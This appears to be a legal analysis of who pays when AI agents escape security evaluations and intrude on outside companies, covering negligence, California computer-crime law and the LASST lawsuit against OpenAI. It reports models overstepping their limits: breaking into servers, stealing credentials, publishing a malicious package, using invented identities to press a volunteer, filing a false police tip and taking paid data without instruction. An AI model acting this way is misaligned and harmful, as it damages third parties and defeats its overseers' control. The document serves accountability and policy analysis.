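The leading California decision is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A natural gas storage facility near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, and thousands of residents temporarily moved away. Local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost. California's Supreme Court held that they could not recover in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The judges worried that liability would have no clear limit. If a shop near the leak could sue, they saw no principled way to exclude its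 suppliers or a shop slightly farther away.

The court recognised an exception for special relationships, such as when a defendant does work that is meant to affect the claimant, but OpenAI's evaluation was not meant to affect Hugging Face. Hugging Face has a better argument in the reasoning behind the rule. The gas company's neighbours lost money because their customers had left, whereas OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's own servers. A court could compensate the owners of computers that the agents entered without also compensating everyone who lost business as a result. That distinction would be reasonable, but the 2019 decision does not establish it.

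Hugging Face could also try to show that it suffered property damage, since a claimant who proves such damage can usually recover the resulting financial losses. It could point to the code that the agents changed and the machines it had to rebuild. The law is unsettled on whether altered data or a server that can no longer be trusted counts as damaged property.

The nearest guidance comes from trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with another person's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its workers. Intel asked for an injunction, saying its staff had wasted time reading the messages and trying to block them. California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel by four votes to three. The emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired their operation, and the majority thought it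 circular to count the effort of stopping harmless messages as the harm.

OpenAI would cite *Hamidi* against any claim for the cost of investigating the break-in and tightening security. But Hamidi used Intel's email system as any outsider could, while OpenAI's agents took control of servers and altered code. A company that must rebuild a server before using it safely has a fair argument that the intruder impaired it. Trespass to chattels, the claim in *Hamidi*, requires an intentional act, and OpenAI did not intend the intrusion. *Hamidi* is therefore more useful to Hugging Face as a guide to what counts as harm to a computer than as the basis for a separate trespass claim.

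Ramakrishnan is more pessimistic. He imagines a model that malfunctions and repeatedly enters someone's online database. It causes no tangible harm or loss of data, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect against it. Citing *Hamidi*, he concludes that tort law currently offers the owner no remedy. His conclusion may be too strong for the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents changed code and compromised machines. But it seems correct for many of the costs, and a less destructive escape could leave an outsider with no claim.

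### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole" and illustrates it with a stock trader's parrot that escapes and makes clever remarks about the market. If a listener loses money by acting on them, the trader owes nothing, even if he could have foreseen the loss. Most people would feel differently about a developer that carelessly lost control of a model that then defrauded someone, but existing negligence law treats the two cases alike.

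Ramakrishnan's first reform would require developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. Developers would still be liable only if they had been careless, but the reform would borrow from the law on intentional wrongs to change which harms they must take care to prevent. For the database example, he suggests borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. His alternative is a duty covering models that violate clear safety expectations of users or third parties.

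He rejects a general duty to avoid causing economic loss because it would reach too far. Even a narrower duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to lawsuits whenever a student used the lessons to cheat someone. Limiting the duty to the misconduct of artificial agents avoids this problem.

He gives several reasons for the change. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. Courts have created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy, when the law lagged behind widely shared ideas of right and wrong. They have also been more willing to protect people from economic loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care. Finally, the developer made the agent and its tendencies, so the developer is more closely connected to the wrong than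 someone who merely gave a wrongdoer an opportunity.

Ramakrishnan supports the last ground with *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. The majority reasoned that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud.

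This precedent suits Hugging Face well, because OpenAI also had a record of its agents' earlier misconduct. The ground about dependence suits it less well, since Hugging Face was not relying on anything the agents told it. The proposed duty would also need rewording, because Ramakrishnan mostly writes of "releasing" agents, and OpenAI never released the research model that most of the attackers ran on. He plainly wants negligence law to cover internal use, so a court that accepted his reasoning would have little reason to limit the duty to released agents. With that change, the reform would remove OpenAI's best defence. Breaking into a company's servers and stealing credentials would be a crime if a human did it deliberately, so Hugging Face could seek its investigation costs without proving damage to property, though it would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

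### Letting a malfunction count as evidence

Ramakrishnan's second reform would make carelessness easier to prove. Normally a judge will end a case before it reaches the jury if the claimant has no evidence of breach. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a claimant could reach the jury by showing that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find negligence without expert testimony or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

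Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction: conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, conduct that violates clear public expectations of safety, or conduct that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as early American product liability law did with "defect".

He thinks outsiders need this help because much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies. Many independent specialists used to work for those companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models, so a claimant may struggle to find an expert witness. The cost of finding one also lowers what a claimant can expect from a settlement. He concedes that if the reform lets claimants win without investigating a developer, they may expose less about how it works. But he considers it unfair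 to make injured people bear extra costs for the public's benefit, and he expects many to investigate anyway because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages.

Courts already have a similar rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse workers had done wrong, but an English court allowed his claim because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. In California, the claimant must show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and that the claimant did not cause the accident. The defendant must then produce evidence that it was careful. If it does, the jury may still infer negligence from the accident.

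Hugging Face could probably satisfy the condition about control, since OpenAI ran the models and the network, although another company wrote the faulty software. The condition about ordinary experience is harder to satisfy because few AI agents have escaped, whereas people have known about barrels for centuries. Weil also believes that serious risk remains even when a developer takes reasonable precautions. If he is right, an escape is not good evidence of carelessness. OpenAI could add that sandboxes sometimes fail because of flaws nobody had found.

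The malfunction doctrine would be easier for Hugging Face to use, because the agents' behaviour fits every definition that Ramakrishnan proposes. He justifies the doctrine by saying that an egregious malfunction suggests that the developer either failed to test for a dangerous tendency or knew of it and released the model anyway. This reasoning makes sense for a chatbot that encourages a customer to commit suicide, but it is weaker for a laboratory test, which a developer may run to discover whether a model has dangerous tendencies. Misbehaviour inside a secure sandbox is weak evidence that the developer was careless. The agent's escape and its access to someone else's computers are better evidence, so courts applying the doctrine to tests should ask whether the containment failed as well as whether the model misbehaved.

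The wider duty would help Hugging Face more than the malfunction doctrine would. OpenAI has already published enough about what happened in May, June and July for a jury to consider whether it was careless, but evidence of carelessness would not overcome the bar on pure economic loss. An outsider harmed by a more secretive developer would need both reforms, because it might know only that a model had broken into its computers.

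## Intrusions during tests run by contractors and public evaluators

OpenAI built and ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In several other intrusions that came to light in 2026, someone other than the developer had set up or run the test. An outsider harmed by such an intrusion is more likely to find a defendant that can pay, but each defendant can blame someone else.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

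After OpenAI announced the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had entered the systems of three organisations, each time during a test in an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for several developers.

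Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, and its name happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, attacked the real one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose login details the model stole and used. In the remaining incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

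Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a similar account, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers. A claimant would want to see the two companies' correspondence, because a misunderstanding could mean that someone at one of them thought the connection was intended.

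The earliest of these intrusions dated from April, so some went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found all three on 24 July and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July, although it could reach only two victims at first. Neither had detected anything. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, also in an environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic's first search had missed it, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

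Anthropic also changed its explanation in September. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

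This change could affect how a jury divides the blame between whoever set up an environment with an open connection and the company that trained a reckless model, since both failures can cause the same harm. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that an outsider might sue. METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently. That work is separate from the report on Anthropic's research that METR published in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

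### The Meta and Google cases

The intrusion that Meta blamed on Irregular's misconfiguration became public on 5 August. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the victim's internal systems. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). It is unclear who first noticed the Meta and Google intrusions or how long it took them.

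OpenAI's models also compromised outside organisations during tests run by Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular attributes the incidents its customers disclosed after 30 July to the same problem in one test scenario. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. That helps to explain the delay, but if one faulty scenario went to several developers, each of them also had a chance to check the connection.

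Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape", apparently because the models did not have to break through a barrier. But an outsider suffers the same loss whether or not a model had to break through one.

The Record reported criticism that Irregular had disclosed less about its tests than the UK's AI Security Institute had about its own. Irregular's post does not identify the customers or models involved, so a victim who had only that post would not know which developer to sue.

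### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. Developers let it switch off their filters against dangerous hacking requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

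In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer was cautious and refused, which is the main reason AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody therefore seems to have a claim for damages.

AISI configured these runs itself and connected them to the internet so that agents could download tools. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Anthropic's incidents took much longer to detect. However, AISI relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

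AISI does not call this an escape, because it had allowed internet access. That distinction would not protect it from a negligence claim. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. AISI could argue that it did not expect agents to deceive real people, and that open access was common practice among evaluators.

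### Paying for a contractor's mistake

An employer is vicariously liable for its employees, but a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. Courts mainly ask whether the company had the right to control how the contractor did the work. Meta's description of Irregular as an independent company fits this rule, but a court would also look at the actual relationship.

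The rule does not protect a developer from its own negligence. Anthropic wrote the instructions for its models, ran the models without the usual filters and did not limit where they could search. It concedes that checking internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raises similar doubts about Meta's own containment, monitoring and process for approving weaker safeguards during tests.

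Some duties also stay with the hirer even when someone else does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly, and she hit another car. California's Supreme Court held her liable although she had not been careless, because she could not pass her duty to keep the brakes in working order on to the mechanic. An outsider could argue that a developer likewise cannot pass its duty to contain a hacking model on to a contractor.

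The developer would reply that the court relied on brake safety statutes and on the risk of serious injury. Another exception covers work that is likely to cause physical harm unless someone takes special precautions, but it fits poorly when a break-in causes only financial loss. For now, an outsider would have a stronger claim by proving that the developer itself was careless.

In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Closer supervision should make escapes rarer, but it may also make it harder for a developer to blame its testers, because a company that keeps control over a contractor's safety measures can be liable for using that control carelessly.

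### Dividing a $10 million loss

Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect full damages from any one of the parties whose fault caused the same harm. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, and the claimant's damages fall by the claimant's own percentage. California's Supreme Court combined the two rules in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). It also allowed a defendant that pays more than its share to recover the excess from the others.

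California voters narrowed joint liability in 1986, but only for non-economic harm such as pain and distress. The costs of an intrusion are mostly economic, so joint liability still applies to most of them.

Suppose an escaped model does $10 million of harm to a payroll company, and a court accepts that negligence law covers the loss. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer for removing filters without checking the set-up, 30% to a testing contractor for leaving a connection open, and 10% to the payroll company for ignoring warnings about a weak password. It assigns no fault to the model because the model is not a legal person.

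The payroll company's damages are therefore $9 million. If the contractor is insolvent, the developer has to pay all of it, and its $3 million claim against the contractor is worthless. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases, so the payroll company would collect only the developer's $6 million share there.

| Situation | Developer pays | Contractor pays | Payroll company bears |
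|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $6m | $3m | $1m |
| Contractor insolvent, joint liability | $9m | $0 | $1m |
| Contractor insolvent, separate shares only | $6m | $0 | $4m |
| Developer insolvent, joint liability | $0 | $9m | $1m |

Joint liability can be harsh on a small contractor. If the developer becomes insolvent, the contractor owes $9 million despite bearing only 30% of the fault, and may become insolvent too. The argument for the rule is that someone has to cover the developer's unpaid share, and the payroll company was the least to blame and had no say in the test.

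### Contracts that move the loss

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. A developer might require its testing contractor to indemnify it against claims by outsiders, or the contractor might insist on capping its liability to the developer at the amount of its fee. Neither term binds the payroll company, which did not sign the contract and can still sue both the developer and the contractor.

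Suppose the contractor is solvent but its contract caps what it owes the developer at $500,000. If the payroll company collects $9 million from the developer, the developer gets back only $500,000 instead of $3 million. If the contractor had promised a full indemnity, the developer might try to recover the whole $9 million, but California courts read such promises narrowly and usually require clear wording before one company must pay for another's active negligence. An indemnity from an insolvent contractor is worth little unless the contractor has insurance.

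Neither Anthropic nor Irregular mentions an indemnity in its account. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it was describing how its engineers review mistakes, not promising to compensate anyone.

### The other companies in the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software, so OpenAI might try to shift part of the blame to the supplier. But a flaw does not prove that the supplier was careless, since even careful programmers make mistakes. The supplier could also argue that its product was meant to deliver software packages, and that OpenAI chose to rely on it to contain thousands of hacking agents. A jury that blamed the supplier at all would probably assign it a small share of the fault.

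A defendant with a small share of the fault can owe more than that share when another defendant cannot pay. Suppose the 10% in the earlier example belonged to a software supplier instead of the payroll company, so that the payroll company could recover all $10 million. California courts divide an insolvent defendant's share among the solvent ones in proportion to their fault. If the contractor could not pay, the developer would owe six-sevenths of the contractor's $3 million share and the supplier one-seventh, for totals of about $8.6 million and $1.4 million.

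The agents also passed through other companies' systems on their way to Hugging Face. If a hosting company's customer had left a rented computer open to anyone, Hugging Face might argue that the customer was careless too. *Richards v. Stanley* (1954) suggests that this argument would fail. In that case, California's Supreme Court held that a woman who left her key in her car owed no duty to a man injured by a thief's driving. But a year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the court held that the owners of an unlocked bulldozer could be liable after intruders started it and could not stop it.

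An ordinary computer is more like the car, while OpenAI's agents are more like the bulldozer. A customer who owed no duty to Hugging Face would bear no share of the fault. The customer would also be an outsider and might have a claim against OpenAI for the use of its computer.

### Whether a state evaluator could claim immunity

If AISI's agents had done real damage, the victim could have sued in England. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the British government liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer would be. The victim would still have had to prove negligence and a kind of loss that English law compensates.

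Suing in an American court would be harder because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from lawsuits unless an exception applies. One exception covers some torts that cause injury or property damage in the United States, but courts have read it narrowly. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed his claim because part of the alleged tort had happened abroad. AISI could make the same argument if it ran its agents from Britain.

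Another exception covers commercial activity, which courts identify by the nature of the activity, not its purpose. Since Irregular sells similar tests, a victim could argue that AISI was doing what a private business does. AISI would answer that it was testing models as a public authority, not selling a service. No court is known to have decided this for AI evaluations.

An American agency would have a different defence. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not for policy judgements that the law leaves to officials. That exception might cover a decision to accept some risk in exchange for a realistic test, but it would not cover an employee's failure to follow a specific safety rule.

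The evaluator's immunity would not protect the developer that supplied the model. A company can be liable for entrusting something dangerous to a person it should know will handle it unsafely. This claim would have been weak against Anthropic or OpenAI in July, because AISI was a specialist with a good reputation. It would be stronger against a developer that handed over a model on the same terms after reading AISI's report.

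### The false police tip and the Georgia vote data

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder incidents, some of which involved American government websites. The two that attracted the most attention came from Anthropic's own use of its models.

The false police tip came from a test on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through tasks on randomly chosen webpages and filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not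 trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model was doing its assigned task badly, and a ban on submitting forms might have prevented the tip.

The police website flagged the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reported that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable, but the city would have little to claim in damages.

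Anthropic was using Claude internally for a statistics project when the model requested an access token from a public Georgia state website without being told to. It used the token to get vote data that normally costs money. Georgia officials and Anthropic agree that the model did not enter the voter registration system, according to CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*. Anthropic says the model retrieved only totals, not individual records. Georgia's financial loss may be no more than the unpaid fee.

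In response to the October disclosures, Trump administration officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Notification matters for compensation because an outsider cannot sue over an intrusion it does not know about, and evidence may disappear before it finds out.

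## LASST v. OpenAI and California's bar on blaming the AI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that the agents never attacked, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation over the July break-in at Hugging Face. It filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, but Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". Constantin notes that, according to CNBC, the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

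LASST does not ask for damages, so Hugging Face would get no money for its cleanup even if LASST won completely. The suit matters to other outsiders because it raises the question of whether a company "knowingly" breaks into a computer when its AI agents do so without instructions. LASST also relies on a new California statute that stops defendants from blaming their AI.

### What the state hacking statute offers an outsider

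Section 502 of California's Penal Code, also called the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, makes various kinds of computer intrusion a crime. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated it by knowingly and without permission accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing them to be accessed, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant". The statute uses that term for viruses and other code designed to alter, damage or transmit information without the owner's permission.

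The owner of the computer or data can also sue the intruder for compensation. Under the statute, this expressly includes the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered, damaged or deleted anything. In a negligence claim, a court may refuse to compensate this cost because it looks like pure economic loss. Under section 502, the accounting firm whose server a laboratory's model entered could recover what it paid its investigators, and probably most of its $60,000 bill. Hugging Face could do the same, and it has three years to sue from the attack or from discovering the damage, whichever is later.

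Section 502, however, requires an outsider to prove knowledge, not just the carelessness that is enough for negligence. Hugging Face would find fault fairly easy to prove in a negligence claim but its loss hard to recover, and the reverse under section 502.

### Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly"

Under the Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if he knows the facts that bring his conduct within the statute, even if he doesn't know that the conduct is illegal. So LASST must show that someone at OpenAI knew about the access, but not that anyone there had heard of section 502.

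Suppose an engineer at the laboratory notices at 9 p.m. that the model is inside the accounting firm's server, and lets the test run until morning. From then on, the laboratory would struggle to deny that it was knowingly causing the access. If the engineer goes home without checking and discovers the intrusion a week later, the laboratory may have been careless, but it did not know about the access until then.

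OpenAI's published account resembles the second version, since its staff traced the attack to its agents only after it had ended. LASST therefore has to rely on what OpenAI knew before the attack. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents that it knew were out of control. But knowing that agents are out of control is different from knowing that they are entering, or will enter, another company's computers. The warning signs from May and June are much better evidence that OpenAI knew the first than that it knew the second. LASST's case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that an employee had learned in May that agents were using Hugging Face users' access keys.

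According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, because otherwise people could escape liability by taking care not to find out. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) was a patent case about a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and that recklessness is not enough. A California court need not adopt this federal test for section 502, but it would probably look for something similar.

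OpenAI has a good answer on the second requirement because it made repairs before restarting its evaluations in July. The repairs proved inadequate, but a company trying not to learn about a problem does not usually investigate and repair it. LASST can point to the on-call staff who advised in June that the run could continue after an alert, but they had looked into the alert first, so their advice looks more like poor judgement than deliberate ignorance.

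Lotz reports that LASST also says OpenAI broke the hacking statute by disabling its safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* also reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to supervise the agents carefully once the safeguards were off. These are strong allegations of negligence, but they would help to prove knowledge only if someone at OpenAI had concluded that the agents would break into other companies.

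A developer might have the required knowledge simply because it runs so many agents. If it launches 30,000 agents, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into an outsider's computer, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. A developer that knew these figures would be almost certain of a break-in, even though it expected each agent to behave. Tort law often treats near-certainty as intent, but the Restatement of Torts warns against using that rule where the defendant knows only that a large activity will eventually hurt someone. A railway company, for example, can be confident that its trains will injure somebody this year, but it does not injure people on purpose. The Restatement would apply the rule only when the defendant is nearly certain of harming a particular victim or someone in a small group in a particular place. OpenAI could argue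 that Hugging Face was one of a vast number of companies its agents could have reached on the internet. That argument is weaker than it would be for most victims, because OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May.

Different employees of a large company can also know different facts. One team noticed forbidden internet access in May, and other staff handled the takeover of the package service in June. Courts disagree about whether a claimant can combine facts known to different employees to prove knowledge or intent. If no individual at OpenAI had enough information to expect the attack, the court's position on this question could decide the claim.

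Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, observes that breaching a real company "was never the assigned task". This helps OpenAI but does not settle the matter, because a company can knowingly cause something it never asked for. A company that did not direct its agents can still violate section 502, provided that the right people knew what the agents were doing. The public evidence does not yet show that anyone at OpenAI knew what they were doing.

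LASST also alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly". Some transcripts support this, because in them the agents called their own conduct out of scope or unethical. But the allegation would satisfy the statute only if a court treated the agents' state of mind as OpenAI's, which no court is known to have done.

### The federal statute requires intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar offence of accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, but the access must be intentional. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986. The Senate committee responsible for the change said it wanted to protect people who access someone else's files by accident, and that the access had to be the person's conscious objective.

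That standard favors OpenAI, which wanted the agents to attack targets inside the test and stay away from everything else. Even proof that its engineers expected an escape would not show that they wanted one, although some courts might accept proof that they were nearly certain it would happen instead.

The closest older case is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which also involved a program that spread further than its author planned. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant it to spread quietly, but it multiplied so fast that it crashed machines across the United States. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage.

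Under *Morris*, a developer who sends a program into other people's computers cannot avoid liability by arguing that the program did more harm than expected. But Morris wrote his worm to enter those computers, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter any outside computer, so the decision supports OpenAI's critics less than it may seem to.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) suggests how a developer could lose this protection. Power Ventures ran software that collected data from Facebook with the permission of Facebook's users. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, but it continued. A federal appeals court held it liable under both the federal statute and section 502 for what it did after the letter, even though software had carried out the access. If a victim tells a developer that its agents are inside the victim's systems and the developer keeps them running, it will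 find it very hard to deny knowledge or intent.

The federal statute also lets victims sue for compensation if their losses, including the cost of responding to the intrusion, reach $5,000 in a year. But it excludes lawsuits over the negligent design of software, so a victim could not use it to sue a laboratory merely for training its model badly.

### What section 1714.46 removes

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars the autonomy defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Lawmakers passed the section in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about six months before the break-in.

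The statute covers a wide range of AI systems and defendants. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, state law already defined AI as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that attacks a server easily meets that definition. The words "developed, modified, or used" cover a testing contractor as well as the developer. They don't require the developer to have released the model, so a laboratory cannot avoid the statute by saying that its model was only a research prototype.

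The statute does not limit other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or organisations. The table applies these rules to arguments a developer might make after an escape.

| The developer's argument | Probable result under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agents decided to attack by themselves, so the company is not liable | Barred |
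| No reasonable company would have expected an attack on an outsider | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The claimant would have suffered the same loss anyway | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| A contractor left the internet connection open | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |
| Nobody at the company knew about the access | Allowed, because it denies something the claimant must prove |

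Some arguments will be hard to classify. For example, a developer might say that its model behaved so strangely that nobody could have predicted it. The statute permits arguments about foreseeability, but this one depends on the model's independence, which the statute says is no defence. A sensible reading would let the developer show what a careful company could have known in advance, but not argue that a model's choice relieves it of responsibility for a danger it should have foreseen. On causation, the developer could still argue that better precautions would have made no difference, but not that the model's decision to attack broke the causal chain. No appellate court is known to have interpreted the statute, so these are predictions.

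The statute probably changes negligence cases less than its supporters hope, because older law already gave the autonomy defence little support. It does save claimants from having to argue against that defence in every case, and it stops defendants from telling a jury that the AI, which nobody can sue, is really to blame.

### Why barring a defence does not prove knowledge

LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm, "and it is thus responsible". In a post about the case, quoted by Business Today, LASST says that developers cannot avoid the consequences of unsafe actions "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'". Section 1714.46 supports the statement in the post but not the conclusion in the complaint, because it does not set out when a developer is liable.

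A claimant has to prove every element of a claim before the defendant needs a defence. Even if OpenAI offered no evidence or argument at trial, LASST would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. Without evidence that anyone knew, LASST would lose the claim under section 502 even though OpenAI had never mentioned its agents' autonomy.

LASST could argue more modestly that if OpenAI may not say the agents acted on their own, a court should treat their access as OpenAI's. That reading would be reasonable, and it would spare LASST from arguing about whether OpenAI "caused" what the agents did. But section 502 requires knowing access, and treating the agents' actions as OpenAI's does not establish what OpenAI knew. A statute would need explicit wording to make developers answer for their models' mental states, especially because courts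 usually read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

Whitmer told Lotz that he wants legal mechanisms that tie harm by an agent "back to a responsible human" or company. Section 1714.46 partly achieves this by preventing the company from blaming the agent, but the claimant still needs a rule that makes the company liable.

### Why LASST uses the Unfair Competition Law

Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under section 502, so LASST sues instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law protects the public as well as competitors, and a single act can violate it.

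Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is "unlawful" if it violates almost any other law, including a criminal statute. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's Supreme Court let a private company sue shops under that law for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the criminal statute gave the company no right to sue. LASST uses section 502 in the same way. It must prove that OpenAI violated section 502, so it still faces the problem of proving knowledge.

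LASST can avoid that problem by relying on the ban on "unfair" practices. Conduct can be unfair without violating another law, and the Unfair Competition Law does not itself require knowledge or intent. LASST calls it "fundamentally unfair" for OpenAI to make others bear the harm of its unsafe decisions. Lotz reads this as an allusion to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. LASST's point is that a company should not create a danger and leave others to pay for protection against it.

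California courts have not settled what "unfair" means outside disputes between competitors. Some judges weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, which would lead to arguments like those over carelessness in a negligence claim. Others require a connection to a policy that lawmakers have already adopted. LASST could then cite the policy against computer intrusion in section 502 and the duty under SB 53 to plan for dangers from internal use. Unfairness looks like LASST's better claim on the evidence now public, but it is also the less predictable one because so much depends on how the judge weighs harm against usefulness.

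### Whether staff time gives LASST standing

Standing is a claimant's right to bring a particular case. *Stop Youth Addiction* allowed people to sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having been harmed, and some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. In 2004 California voters changed the rule, so a private claimant must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property as a result of the challenged practice.

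According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the break-in, and that it has given three such briefings. In its complaint, LASST says the incident "required" it to divert resources from its normal activities, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

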